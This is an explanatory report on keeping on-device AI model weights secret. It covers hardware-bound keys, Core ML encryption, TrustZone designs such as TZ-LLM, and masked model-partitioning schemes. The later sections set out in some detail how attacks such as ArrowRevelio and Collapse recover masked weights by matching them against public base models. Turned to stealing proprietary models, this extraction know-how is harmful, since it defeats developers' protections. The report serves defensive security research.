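Software running outside a phone's secure hardware cannot keep a secret from an owner who can read everything it reads. A chip can protect a secret better because its manufacturer can build in a secret number, called the device-unique key, that ordinary programs cannot read. A hardware-bound key is any key that works on only one chip, either because it is the device-unique key or because the device stores it encrypted under that key.

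A hardware-bound key can provide device binding, which makes an encrypted model useless if it is copied to another device. It does not by itself provide confidentiality, which would prevent the holder of the right device from reading the weights. Suppose a phone uses such a key to decrypt a model and then puts the weights in ordinary memory. The encrypted file is useless on any other phone, but the owner can root this one, copy the weights from memory and post them online. Decrypted weights work on any device, so device binding does little to stop an attacker who can defeat confidentiality.

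### From the chip's key to a running model

Call the weights *W*, the key that encrypts them *M*, and the phone's device-unique key *D*. The phone stores two things:

model file = Enc(*M*, *W*)

wrapped key = Enc(*D*, *M*)

Encrypting one key under another is called wrapping. It lets the developer give every customer the same model file, because only the short wrapped key has to differ from phone to phone. Someone who copies the model file and the wrapped key to a second phone cannot unwrap the model key *M* there, because that phone has a different device key *D*. But anyone who learns *M* on one phone can decrypt the model file from any of the phones. Giving each customer a different *M* would not help much, because every file would still contain the same weights.

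The chip must also let only the right software use *D*, which is the purpose of secure boot. When the phone starts, it runs a small program that the manufacturer fixed in the chip. That program checks the manufacturer's signature on the next program before starting it, and each program checks its successor in the same way. The chain includes the small operating system inside the secure hardware. Without these checks, an attacker could install his own version of that system and have it unwrap *M*.

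The secure operating system then unwraps *M*, decrypts the weights and runs the model. All of this must happen inside the secure hardware to keep the weights confidential. The developer's server should also require attestation before it first sends *M* to a phone, or it may send the key to a program imitating secure hardware.

### Core ML encryption on Apple devices

Apple has offered encryption for models in its Core ML framework since 2020. *Use model deployment and security with Core ML* (2020), an Apple talk for developers, describes the process. The developer requests a key through Xcode, Apple's programming tool. Apple's server creates the key, links it to the developer's team account, keeps one copy and sends back another. Xcode compiles the model into the form that Apple devices run, then encrypts it. The developer can put the encrypted model in the app or have devices download it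 from Apple's servers.

When the app first loads the model, the operating system fetches the key from Apple and stores it. After that, the device can load the model without a network connection. The developer has little to do beyond adding one setting that points to the key file, according to *Encrypting a Model in Your App* in Apple's current documentation.

The engineers said that the model is encrypted "at rest and in transit" and that the decrypted model exists only in memory. Nayan and colleagues note that after decryption such a model works like any unencrypted one. Core ML therefore protects the file, but it is not guaranteed to keep the model secret from a device owner who can read the app's memory.

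Apple's device binding is also looser than the scheme above. Any iPhone with the app can get the key from Apple, so the model is tied more to the developer's account and Apple's key service than to a single chip. A rival who copies the encrypted file into his own app should not receive the key, because the key belongs to the original developer's team. The developer's copy of the key is a separate risk. Apple's engineers suggested sharing it with colleagues through a secure store, and anyone who stole it from there could decrypt the model without attacking a phone.

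Pastuszak (2026), in *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, found that Xcode encrypts the model with AES-128, a standard cipher with a 16-byte key, and that FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, handles the key on the device. FairPlay's code is heavily obfuscated, and he failed to obtain the key. He was still able to use someone else's encrypted model by attaching a debugger to a running app, tracing the point where the app passes inputs to the model, and supplying his own inputs.

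Pastuszak obtained neither the key nor the weights, so his method is not extraction, and he could use the model only on a device that was already running the app. Device binding and confidentiality can therefore both hold while the device's holder uses the model in ways the developer never allowed. His result does not show that the weights are safe in memory, because he describes no attempt to copy them from there.

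Apple has published little about how much the scheme relies on hardware. In a forum post titled *Core ML model decryption on Intel chips*, a developer reports that an encrypted model loaded on Macs with Apple's M2 and M4 chips but failed on an older Mac with an Intel processor. This suggests decryption needs something specific to Apple's chips, although Apple could have chosen not to support Intel machines for other reasons.

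The app also depends on the key service. *ML models failed to decrypt and load*, a developer's post, describes an app whose encrypted models suddenly stopped loading for users, with an error message about fetching the key from Apple's server. The service gives the developer only weak revocation, because withholding the key stops devices that have never loaded the model but not devices that have already stored the key.

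### Android phones and edge boards

Most Android phones use processors based on designs from Arm, and their secure hardware is usually Arm's TrustZone, which runs a small, separate operating system. Google offers phone makers one such system, called Trusty, and other companies sell alternatives. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Trusty TEE*, a single party develops all the programs that run in Trusty and packages them with the system in one signed image, which the phone checks at start-up. Trusty does not support programs from other developers.

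Those built-in programs include KeyMint, which provides a service that Android's security features use, according to STMicroelectronics' documentation for its own chips. Through Android, an ordinary app can have the secure hardware create and protect a key, then use that key to encrypt its model key. But the app still has to decrypt and run the model outside the secure hardware. An Android developer can therefore bind a model to a device on most phones, but can't keep it confidential. Samsung's Knox, which encrypts models in several formats, has the same limit, since Nayan and colleagues found that it also decrypts them into the device's memory.

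A company that makes a whole product, such as a camera or a robot, has more freedom because it controls all the software on the board. NVIDIA's *Trusty, a Trusted Execution Environment*, an older guide to its Jetson boards, explains how manufacturers can write their own programs for the secure hardware. It includes a sample program for boards whose maker has burned encryption keys into fuses, tiny chip elements that can be set only once. The sample protects an encrypted package that can contain further keys. STMicroelectronics' *How to build TEE for Android* similarly explains how to build another secure operating system, OP-TEE, into a board's start-up software.

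Such a manufacturer can complete the chain from the chip's key to its own program inside the secure hardware. Running a large model there is harder because these systems were designed for small tasks.

### Why an 8 GB model does not fit easily into TrustZone

TrustZone switches the phone's main processor between a secure state and an ordinary state instead of adding a second processor. The memory controller can block ordinary programs from up to eight regions of memory, each of which must be one unbroken stretch. The system also assigns devices such as the neural processor to the secure or the ordinary side.

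A language model needs gigabytes of memory, far more than a program that matches fingerprints, and Wang and colleagues designed TZ-LLM to supply it. Their main example is Llama 3 8B, whose 8 billion weights take up about 8 GB when stored at 8 bits each. The whole program needs 8.4 GB. Commodity smartphones have at most 24 GB of memory, so permanently reserving 8.4 GB would make at least a third of it unavailable to other apps.

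The alternative is to borrow the memory when the user asks a question and return it afterwards. Done simply, this adds 11.6 seconds before the model can begin working on the prompt:

| Step | Time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the model's software | 2.3 s | Reading the model's description and preparing to split text into tokens |
| Reserving secure memory | Up to 4.2 s | Moving other programs' data to clear one unbroken stretch |
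| Reading the weights from storage | About 4.2 s | Transferring 8 GB at roughly 2 GB per second |
| Decrypting the weights | 0.9 s | Undoing the encryption that protects the file in storage |

The reading time is the 11.6-second total minus the time for the other three steps. Secure hardware accounts for about 5 of the 11.6 seconds, which go to reserving memory and decrypting. The rest goes to loading software and reading weights, which an unprotected model starting from storage also has to do.

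### How TZ-LLM hides the loading time

A model like Llama 3 8B always uses its layers in the same order, so TZ-LLM can prepare later layers while it calculates with earlier ones. Suppose a model has four layers that each take one second to load and one second to calculate. The whole run takes eight seconds if the system loads every layer before it starts calculating, but five if it loads each layer while calculating the previous one.

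The same processor cores have to clear memory, decrypt weights and do part of the model's arithmetic. TZ-LLM first runs any calculation that is ready. If none is ready, it does the preparation needed for the earliest waiting calculation. It splits this preparation into small pieces so that an urgent calculation can interrupt it. It also saves a copy of the software's initialized state, which removes most of the 2.3 seconds.

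After answering a prompt, TZ-LLM can keep some weights in secure memory if other apps do not need the space. It keeps the first layers' weights because the model uses them first, and the rest can load during the calculation. When it has to return memory, it releases the last layers' weights first, so the remaining weights stay in one unbroken stretch.

This approach suits models that use all their weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some groups of weights for each token, but TZ-LLM loads every group, including those the current answer never uses.

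### Sharing the neural processor

Fast loading would achieve little if the main processor, which is much slower than the neural processor, then had to do all the arithmetic. TZ-LLM cannot keep the neural processor permanently on the secure side because other apps also use it, for tasks such as recognising objects in photos.

A driver is the software that operates a device. The existing driver for the neural processor on Wang and colleagues' test board, together with the parts of the operating system it relies on, has about 60,000 lines of code. Putting a second copy in the secure hardware would add all its flaws to the code that protects the weights. Switching the processor between two full drivers would also take 32 milliseconds each time.

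Wang and colleagues wrote a small second driver, about 1,000 lines long, that starts jobs in the secure hardware and collects their results. The ordinary driver still manages power and the job queue. When the model needs the neural processor, the small driver places an empty job in that queue. When this job reaches the front, the ordinary driver hands control to the small driver.

The small driver then blocks the ordinary side from the neural processor's controls, waits for any earlier job to finish, and only then gives the neural processor access to secure memory, so that a job an attacker started earlier cannot copy the weights out. The driver also numbers its jobs and checks them before they run, so that a compromised operating system cannot repeat or reorder them. When the job is done, the driver returns the neural processor to the ordinary side.

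### What the protection costs

Wang and colleagues tested four models, with 1.1 to 8 billion weights, on three sets of typical phone tasks. They compared TZ-LLM with an unprotected version that also loads its weights from storage for each request. On average, TZ-LLM took 5.2 to 28.3% longer to produce the first token, depending on the model and the tasks, and produced later tokens 1.3 to 4.9% more slowly.

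These figures depend on the comparison and on the length of the prompt. With 128-token prompts, the delay before the first token grew by 22.2 to 55.3%, because the calculation was too short to hide the extra work. Compared with an unprotected model already in memory, the overhead reached 8.5 times for some prompts, but only 13.0 to 18.9% at 512 tokens. A user who asks one short question after another would notice the difference most, unless the phone has enough spare memory to keep part of the model loaded.

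The researchers also filled much of the board's memory to make the test harder, so the results are more cautious than those from an idle machine would be. But the board was an Orange Pi, a small computer with a fast solid-state drive, and not a phone. Heat, battery life and slower storage could change the figures on a phone.

### Physical attacks and side channels

TZ-LLM is meant to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the phone's ordinary operating system. It does not cover physical attacks on the memory chips, such as cold-boot attacks, because TrustZone does not encrypt memory. In a cold-boot attack, someone restarts the phone or removes its memory chips and reads the data before it fades. Wang and colleagues leave this problem to future chips that encrypt memory. The omission is serious for a model developer because the attacker may own the phone and can take it apart.

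The design also does not defend against side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing or power use. TZ-LLM reveals the size of each block of weights and the duration of each job to the ordinary side. Wang and colleagues argue that these clues may expose the model's structure but not the values of its weights. They knew of no public report that anyone had stolen an on-device language model this way.

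Work on smaller models gives some reason for caution. *Model Extraction Attack against On-device Deep Learning with Power Side Channel* describes an attack based on the power consumption of a Jetson Nano board while it ran models. The success rate reached 96.7% in a "close world" setting and 87.5% in an "open world" one. These terms usually distinguish targets the attacker has studied beforehand from unfamiliar ones, so the rates may reflect how well the attack recognises a type of model more than how well it recovers exact weights. *Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels*, a review of such attacks, also tested common methods on a commercial accelerator and found practical limitations.

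### A failure in the boot chain of MediaTek phones

In March 2026, the security team at Ledger, which sells devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, disclosed a flaw in phones with MediaTek processors. The Defiant's *Ledger Uncovers Security Vulnerability That Could Affect 25% of Android Phones* reports that the team connected a Nothing CMF Phone 1 to a laptop by USB and, within 45 seconds, recovered its PIN, decrypted its storage and extracted the secret recovery phrases from six cryptocurrency apps. The attack extracted the root keys for the phone's storage encryption before Android loaded.

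The weakness was in MediaTek's secure boot chain, according to The Block's *Ledger researchers expose Android flaw enabling wallet seed theft in seconds*. Ledger's researchers estimated that 25% of Android phones could be affected, but Ledger has a commercial interest in showing that phones are unsafe for keys. Particle News' *Reports point to wider impact from MediaTek TEE flaw* reports that Trustonic, which makes the secure operating system that Ledger named, rejected the blame and said the same version was secure on other chips.

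SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the flaw could affect any security software that relies on a secret value supplied by MediaTek's boot process. The accounts of the attack do not mention AI models, but if a phone used that value to protect a wrapped model key, an attacker could unwrap the key and decrypt every copy of the model file encrypted with it.

MediaTek sent phone makers a fix on 5 January, according to Particle News, and each maker then had to pass it on to its customers. IT Brief New Zealand notes that the timing varies by manufacturer and phone model. Installing the update solves the problem for someone protecting a cryptocurrency wallet, but it may not for a model developer, because the attacker can decline the update or buy an old phone. The developer can refuse to send keys to phones with outdated software, but this also cuts off honest customers, and an attacker with a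 phone's root keys might be able to forge the phone's report about its software.

### Why few app developers can use secure hardware

TZ-LLM needed fairly small changes to existing systems, with 112 lines of code in the secure operating system, 364 in Linux and about 2,200 in the software that runs the model. An app developer cannot change either operating system, because the phone maker controls and signs both. Any new program in the secure hardware is also a risk to the phone maker, since a flaw in it could endanger payments and fingerprints. The Android Open Source Project urges extreme care when adding one.

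Research prototypes do not remove this obstacle. Nayan and colleagues gave two graduate students up to a week to get each published project working. The students reproduced all seven listed defences that protect the model files in an app. Of the six that protect models on the device itself, mostly with secure hardware, they reproduced only three. Some of those six would need hardware changes.

One of the reproducible designs, ShadowNet, splits a model between secure hardware and an accelerator. The reviewers repeated its results with the models from the original paper, in a mode that simulates the secure hardware. To use ShadowNet, they had to prepare the model, choose how to disguise it, divide it, generate separate weights for the secure part and write two programs. They could not test it on any of the models they collected from real apps.

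Those apps show how little the research had changed ordinary practice. Nayan and colleagues searched about 210,000 Android packages from 2020 onwards and found 16,500 models, of which about 3,000 were distinct. The second-hand extraction rates mentioned earlier come from this survey, and the original paper confirms that the 16,500 are models, not apps. The researchers suspect that many developers leave models unprotected because most available tools belong to one vendor, while the few research tools focus on TensorFlow, which accounted for about 7% of the models they collected. Slow decryption is a less convincing explanation for small models, because a Pixel 6 decrypted a 1 MB file in 0.02 seconds.

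Published attacks also worked less well outside the laboratory. The reviewers tried to copy ten randomly chosen encrypted models from memory with Sun and colleagues' tool, but did not recover a complete, usable model. Some apps blocked the tool, and others required a foreign phone number or a local bank account to run the model. A determined competitor could get past some of those barriers, so the result is weak evidence that the models were safe.

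Phone makers are much better placed to protect their own models, since they control the secure operating system and can add a program to it. They could also offer that program as a service. An app developer would upload an encrypted model, and the phone would run it out of the phone owner's reach. Core ML already has a similar arrangement for distributing keys, but it runs the decrypted model in ordinary memory. Servers can run a customer's whole program inside a protected virtual machine. Doing the same on phones would avoid the need for the maker's permission, but Wang and colleagues point out that mobile devices do not yet have the hardware for it.

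## Splitting a model between secure hardware and an ordinary accelerator

Partitioning a model means running part of it in a protected place and the rest in an unprotected one. On a single device, the protected place is the secure hardware and the unprotected place is usually the accelerator. Developers can also split a model between a device and a server, but the holder then controls only one of the two machines.

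TZ-LLM keeps the whole model under the secure hardware's control, even while the neural processor works on it. Splitting the model leaves the accelerator on the ordinary side, because secure hardware is slow. *SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) reports timings for a cut-down, four-layer version of Meta's Llama 2 on a desktop computer. The model produced 17.40 tokens per second on the graphics processor and 1.81 inside SGX, the secure hardware in some Intel processors. Secure memory is often scarce as well. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives 16 to 64 MB as the usual amount under TrustZone. A single matrix in one layer of Llama 3 8B takes 112 MB at 16 bits per weight.

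### Why a perfect mask saves no work

A layer of a language model multiplies an input matrix *X*, with one row per token, by a weight matrix *W*. In a masked partition, the secure hardware masks *W* and stores the result, *W̃*, in ordinary memory. The accelerator computes *XW̃*, and the secure hardware removes the effect of the mask to get *XW*. Unlike obfuscation in software alone, this method keeps the secret needed to undo the mask in secure hardware, where the device's holder cannot read it.

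The most obvious mask is a matrix *R* of random numbers, as large as *W*:

*W̃* = *W* + *R*

*XW* = *XW̃* − *XR*

This mask hides the weights completely if all the numbers are whole and wrap around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock, and each entry in *R* is equally likely to take any value. *W̃* could then have come from any *W* with equal probability.

In the second line, calculating *XR* takes as much arithmetic as calculating *XW*, because *R* is as large as *W*. For a 768 × 768 matrix, each takes 589,824 multiplications per token. The secure hardware therefore saves no work by using the accelerator and could calculate *XW* itself. It also cannot calculate *XR* in advance, because it does not know *X* until someone uses the model.

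### The four cheap masks

A useful mask needs some structure that makes it easy to remove. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, the source of the surrogate-model attack described at the start, identifies four such masks in earlier designs. The times below are for a 768-by-768 matrix and 768 tokens. The multiplication itself took about 0.25 milliseconds (ms) on the accelerator.

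| Mask | What it does to *W* | How the secure hardware removes it | Time to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, *S* | Adds random numbers to a few entries | Subtracts *XS*, which is quick because *S* is almost all zeros | 7.4 ms |
| Low-rank, *L* | Adds noise to every entry, but only along a few directions | Subtracts *XL*, calculated in two small steps | 3.1 ms for one direction, 9.5 ms for four |
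| Column scaling, *D* | Multiplies each column by its own secret number | Divides each column of the result by that number | 0.9 ms |
| Column permutation, *Π* | Shuffles the columns | Puts the columns of the result back in order | 4.1 ms |

The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent columns it has. A 768-by-768 mask of rank 2 is the product of a matrix with two columns and a matrix with two rows. Multiplying by these two matrices in turn takes 3,072 multiplications per token, 192 times fewer than multiplying by a dense mask.

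Any affordable combination of the four masks has the same general form:

*W̃* = (*W* + *S* + *L*)*DΠ*

This holds because combining these masks produces masks of the same kinds. Two shuffles in a row are equivalent to one shuffle, and two scalings to one scaling. A sparse mask is still sparse after shuffling, and the sum of two low-rank masks still has low rank. A designer who stacks more of these steps, in any order, therefore gets another example of the same formula.

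Even masks that take little computation slow a model down. The team behind the Collapse attack built a prototype of one masked design and timed a single block of BERT, a language model from Google. The block took 923 ms. The accelerator's arithmetic took only 6 ms of that, so a faster accelerator would barely have helped. Moving data between the secure hardware and the accelerator took 390 ms, and removing the masks took 461 ms. The prototype used Python and a slow connection, so a commercial version should do much better.

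### How the masks leak

Most developers of specialised models start with a public model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so each column of the private matrix still points in nearly the same direction as the corresponding public column.

Suppose the private matrix has the columns (3, 4) and (1, 0), and the public matrix has the columns (3, 3.8) and (1, 0.1). The secure hardware multiplies the first private column by 2 and the second by 5, then swaps them. The accelerator receives (5, 0) and (6, 8).

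The model still works. For the input (1, 1), the accelerator returns 5 and 14. The secure hardware swaps them back, divides 14 by 2 and 5 by 5, and gets 7 and 1, the same values the original columns would give.

An attacker who reads the accelerator's memory can compare directions by cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

This equals 1 for two columns that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

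| Exposed column | Similarity to public (3, 3.8) | Similarity to public (1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 0.9997 | 0.68 |
| (5, 0) | 0.62 | 0.995 |

The attacker can use the table to undo the swap, because each exposed column clearly matches one public column. The attacker can then shrink (6, 8) to the length of (3, 3.8), which gives roughly (2.90, 3.87). The result has exactly the right direction but is about 3% too short, which a little further training can correct. Real columns contain hundreds of numbers, so false matches are much less likely than in this example.

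The other two masks hide the columns' directions only slightly better. One changes a few of a column's 768 entries, which barely changes the column's direction. The other, a low-rank mask, changes every entry, but only along a few directions that all the columns share. If the only shared direction were the third entry, for example, the attacker could ignore the third entry of every column and compare the rest. The real directions are secret, but they leave a common pattern across the whole matrix that an attacker can look for.

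### From DarkneTZ to ArrowCloak

The earliest designs did not mask the weights they left outside secure hardware. DarkneTZ (2020) put a network's deeper layers in secure hardware, and other systems protected the first or the middle layers. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object in *Amulet* that these designs leave the other layers unprotected. A thief can copy those layers exactly and needs to replace only the protected ones, possibly with layers from a public model.

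Later designs sent the heavy arithmetic to the accelerator in masked form. SOTER (2022) multiplies the weights of an operation by a secret number. ShadowNet (2023) shuffles and scales the filters of image models. It also uses a dense mask, but Collapse reports that it gives the accelerator some information about that mask to save work. TransLinkGuard (2024) shuffles the weights of language models, using a different order in neighbouring layers.

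In 2024, Zhang and colleagues showed that public base models undermine such schemes, because an attacker can compare the exposed weights with the public ones. Their alternative, TEESlice, exposes only public weights by running layers of a public model on the accelerator and keeping what the developer added in small private slices on the secure hardware. An attacker who recorded enough of a layer's inputs and outputs could still calculate its weights, so TEESlice also encrypts the data it sends through the public layers.

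TEESlice requires the developer to retrain the model in this divided form. When Mao and colleagues tested it on three image models and two image datasets, the retrained models' accuracy ranged from 3.2 percentage points below that of the unprotected models to 4.5 points above. The approach suits adapters, which are small and separate from the start. On the four-layer Llama 2, an adapter used 0.1 to 0.3 joules on the graphics processor, compared with 4 to 5 joules for an ordinary layer of weights, so running it in secure hardware should be practical.

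Masked designs remained attractive because they do not require retraining. *Game of Arrows* (2025) then presented ArrowMatch, an attack that works much like the example with two columns. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, explain that it broke five lightweight defences, all of which kept the directions of the weights intact. The same 2025 paper proposed a remedy, ArrowCloak. For each column *w*ᵢ, the secure hardware releases

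*w̄*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ*v*

and then shuffles the results. The numbers *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ differ from column to column, but the secret column *v* is the same for the whole matrix. Adding a multiple of *v* turns each column away from its public counterpart, and ArrowMatch did little better against it than an attacker who could not see the weights at all. Removing the mask is cheap because the secure hardware has to multiply the input by only one column, *v*.

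ArrowCloak's designers also argued that recovering the weights was as hard as Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem that underlies several modern encryption systems. In LWE, an attacker must find a secret from many equations that each contain a small random error. Liu and colleagues found that the argument ran in the wrong direction. The designers needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE, but they had only rewritten ArrowCloak's equation to resemble LWE. The rewritten version also lacked the independent random numbers that LWE assumes, because its "errors" and its equations both depended on the private weights.

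A failed proof does not make a scheme breakable, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so they also built an attack.

### The attacks of 2026

The ArrowRevelio attack works because every column of the masked matrix contains a multiple of the same vector *v*. It estimates the direction of *v* from the whole matrix, removes it, and matches what remains to the public model. It does not need to query the protected model or use the developer's training data.

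In six tests, ArrowRevelio matched 99.92 to 100% of the columns correctly. The rebuilt classification models gave the same answer as the originals for 94.39 to 99.54% of test inputs, and their accuracy differed by at most 1.59 points.

Liu and colleagues then strengthened ArrowCloak by adding noise along more directions. With 64 directions on BERT, the rebuilt model still agreed with the original 95.53% of the time. With 512, agreement fell to 48.05%, no better than guessing on a task with two possible answers, although the attack still matched 99.98% of the columns.

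That protection takes more computation than it saves. For a 768-by-768 matrix, removing a mask of rank 512 takes 786,432 multiplications per token, a third more than the 589,824 the secure hardware would need to calculate *XW* by itself. The two counts are equal at rank 384, so a mask for such a matrix is only worth using if its rank is well below that.

Collapse, published in September 2026, attacks the general form (*W* + *S* + *L*)*DΠ* and therefore every scheme built from the four masks. It assumes that the secure hardware changes its masks every few rounds, except for the sparse mask, which stays the same. Several designs change masks to keep an attacker from accumulating information. The attacker records several masked versions of each matrix and works in three stages.

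1. The attack lines up the columns of different versions. Suppose each low-rank mask has rank 2, and the attacker takes 32 columns from each of two versions. If both sets come from the same 32 original columns, the 64 exposed columns contain only 36 independent directions: 32 from the weights and 2 from each mask. Every mismatched column adds one more, so the count shows how well the sets correspond.
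2. With four versions lined up, the attack works out which directions belong to the low-rank masks and removes them.
3. It matches the columns to the public model by cosine similarity, estimates their lengths, and replaces the entries that the sparse mask seems to have changed with public ones. A short period of training removes most of the remaining errors.

The first two stages exploit the practice of changing the masks, which is meant as a precaution. Each new set of masks gives the attacker another masked version of the same weights, so changing the masks more often can make extraction easier. Keeping the masks fixed would leave Collapse without multiple versions to compare, but ArrowRevelio breaks ArrowCloak from a single version.

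### What Collapse recovered

The Collapse paper tested four models with between 86 million and 1.54 billion weights: BERT-Base, an image model called ViT-Base, and two sizes of Qwen2.5, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The image model sorted pictures into 100 categories, and the others classified sentences or pairs of sentences in up to three tasks. For SST-2, the task of classifying a sentence as positive or negative, the limit of 1% of the training data gave the attacker about 670 labelled sentences.

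The team counts an attack as successful if the surrogate's accuracy is at most five percentage points below the protected model's. The table gives average accuracy over ten combinations of model and task.

| Protection | Masks used | Masked weights used as they are | After Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Sparse | 39.61% | 90.54% |
| LoRO | Low-rank | 41.07% | 90.63% |
| TSQP | Scaling | 40.46% | 90.53% |
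| TransLinkGuard | Permutation | 41.04% | 90.59% |
| ArrowCloak | Low-rank, scaling and permutation | 40.97% | 90.33% |
| General form | All four | 39.69% | 89.97% |

For comparison, an attacker who had the unmasked weights and trained them further on the same 1% of data averaged 91.11%, while one who had only the public model and that data averaged 62.51%. Across all 60 results in the table, Collapse was at most 2.93 points behind the attacker with the unmasked weights.

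The comparison with the public model is less reliable. The smaller Qwen model, trained from its public version, scored 51.17% on SST-2, where guessing gives about 50%. A more skilled imitator might have done better with 670 examples, and the stolen weights would then have added less. Each result comes from a single run, and none of the tasks involved writing text. The small gap to the unmasked weights is stronger evidence because it appeared with every model and scheme. In a separate check on BERT, averaged over three runs, Collapse put every column in its correct place and recovered the low-rank mask with 99.97% similarity.

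### Mixing the columns

Under all four masks, each exposed column comes from a single original column. The Collapse team therefore proposed masks that mix columns. In the earlier example, the secure hardware could release the sum of the two private columns, (4, 4), and the first plus twice the second, (5, 4). The column (4, 4) has a similarity of 0.993 to the public column (3, 3.8) and 0.77 to (1, 0.1). For (5, 4), the similarities are 0.97 and 0.84. Both mixed columns are most similar to (3, 3.8), so simple matching fails. The secure hardware can still recover the private columns with little computation, since twice the first mixed column minus the second gives (3, 4), and the second minus the first gives (1, 0).

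A second new mask mixes the rows in a similar way and changes the input to compensate. With both masks, the BERT block took 903 ms, slightly less than with ArrowCloak. The table shows the accuracy an attacker achieved using only the public model, and the accuracy Collapse achieved against the strongest earlier defence and against the new masks.

| Model and task | Public model only | Collapse, best earlier defence | Collapse, new masks |
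|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 68.44% | 89.44% | 53.40% |
| BERT-Base, MNLI | 45.80% | 83.59% | 35.86% |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 | 58.20% | 92.58% | 59.97% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MNLI | 66.41% | 83.40% | 66.99% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, QNLI | 62.11% | 89.26% | 70.75% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, SST-2 | 51.17% | 91.60% | 66.94% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MNLI | 72.36% | 88.48% | 74.74% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, QNLI | 67.58% | 92.97% | 67.48% |
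| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SST-2 | 69.53% | 95.70% | 63.96% |

On average, Collapse reached 62.23% against the new masks, about the same as the public model alone. This average slightly overstates how well the defence worked, because an attacker can discard Collapse's result and use the public model when Collapse does worse, as on ViT-Base. The low scores therefore do not cancel the high ones. On the smaller Qwen model, Collapse gained almost 9 points on one task and 16 on another.

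The team does not claim that the new masks are secure in general. It tested them only against Collapse, which looks for single columns, and did not adapt the attack to look for mixed columns. ArrowCloak also did well against the attack it was designed to stop, but it was broken after about a year. An earlier scheme, GroupCover, also mixed columns in groups, but it grouped columns that were close to one another, so the public weights may help an attacker guess which columns it mixed.

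### Amulet and its proof

Mao and colleagues take a different approach and use dense masks that the secure hardware does not have to remove after each layer. Amulet multiplies the input and the weights by secret random matrices *P* and *Q*:

*X̃* = *PXQ*₀

*W̃*₁ = *Q*₀⁻¹*W*₁*Q*₁

*X̃W̃*₁ = *P*(*XW*₁)*Q*₁

The two copies of *Q*₀ cancel, and the result has the right mask for the next layer, whose weights begin with *Q*₁⁻¹. The accelerator can therefore run the whole model without using the secure hardware between layers. The secure hardware masks the input at the beginning and unmasks the output at the end.

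Some steps between the layers do not work on numbers mixed in this way. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative numbers with 0, which gives the wrong result if each number is a blend of several others. Before such a step, Amulet turns the blend into a shuffle and hides the real values among scaled copies. ReLU works on shuffled and scaled numbers as long as the scaling factors are positive. Amulet then blends the numbers again.

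Amulet only narrowly fits the definition of partition, because none of the layers with weights runs in the secure hardware. It still qualifies because the secure hardware selects the final answer, and without it the accelerator produces only scrambled numbers.

On a laptop with SGX, Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model on the graphics processor, but was eight to nine times as fast as running the whole model in secure hardware. It also needs fresh random masks for every run, and preparing them took 0.72 seconds for the smallest GPT-2. Mao and colleagues expect the device to prepare them while idle. But a model that writes text runs once for each token, so an answer of 270 tokens could require more than three minutes of preparation.

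The main attraction is a proof that the exposed data contains no information about the weights. Mao and colleagues claim that the mutual information between *W* and everything the attacker observes is exactly zero, meaning that the observations do not reduce uncertainty about *W*, however many queries the attacker makes. The proof assumes that the secure hardware leaks nothing, that the secret matrices are uniformly random, that each run uses new one-time masks, and that the device returns only a final label, without scores.

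The proof has gaps even if the secure hardware works perfectly. It shows that for any *W* there are masks that would produce the observed matrix. But the matrix reveals nothing about *W* only if every *W* is also equally likely to produce it. Amulet draws its mask entries from between −1 and 1, and for a matrix with a single entry *w*, the masked value is *w* times one random number divided by another. This value lies between −1 and 1 half the time if *w* is 1, but only a quarter of the time if *w* is 2, so an observer can learn something about the size of *w* from it.

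The proof also treats each layer separately and assumes independent masks, but a language model's attention blocks, which relate the tokens to one another, share masks between matrices. Two of the matrices in such a block become *N*⁻¹*W*ᵥ*S* and *S*⁻¹*W*ₒ*N*, where *S* is now a secret dense matrix. The attacker can multiply them to cancel *S*, which leaves *N*⁻¹*W*ᵥ*W*ₒ*N*. The diagonal entries of this product have the same sum as those of *W*ᵥ*W*ₒ, whatever *N* is, so the attacker learns an exact fact about the private weights. That sum is far from enough to reconstruct the model, and Amulet's masks may still be much harder to remove than ArrowCloak's. But Mao and colleagues did not attempt an extraction. They compared the statistics of masked and original weights, and that comparison would not detect this kind of leak.

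### What SecureInfer tested

SecureInfer assigns each part of a language model to secure hardware or the graphics processor according to how sensitive the part is and how much computing it needs. The secure hardware holds the main weight matrices and any adapters, and sends large multiplications to the graphics processor in masked form. The paper's summary also assigns the non-linear steps to secure hardware, but its detailed list assigns functions such as ReLU to the graphics processor. A four-layer version of Llama 2 produced 8.44 tokens per second with SecureInfer, 4.7 times as many as in secure hardware alone.

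SecureInfer's security test provides little evidence about how well partitioning protects weights. The attacker asked the model 1,000 questions and trained a smaller model to imitate the answers, rather than extracting the weights. The copy's tokens matched the original's 82.6% of the time without protection and 56.4% with SecureInfer. Partitioning alone doesn't change the model's answers, so it cannot hinder an attacker who learns only from them. The improvement probably came from SecureInfer's other defence, which adds small random changes to the output. No one in the test tried to recover weights from the masked matrices, as a phone's owner could.

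The tests of Amulet, SecureInfer and the attack by Saini and colleagues used SGX on ordinary computers and servers. SGX lets developers install their own programs, but the secure hardware in most phones does not.

### Is a model without a public base safer?

ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and the last stage of Collapse all need a public model that resembles the private one. If a developer trains a model from scratch and never publishes it, attackers have no such model to compare against, so they lose the easiest way to work out the order of the columns.

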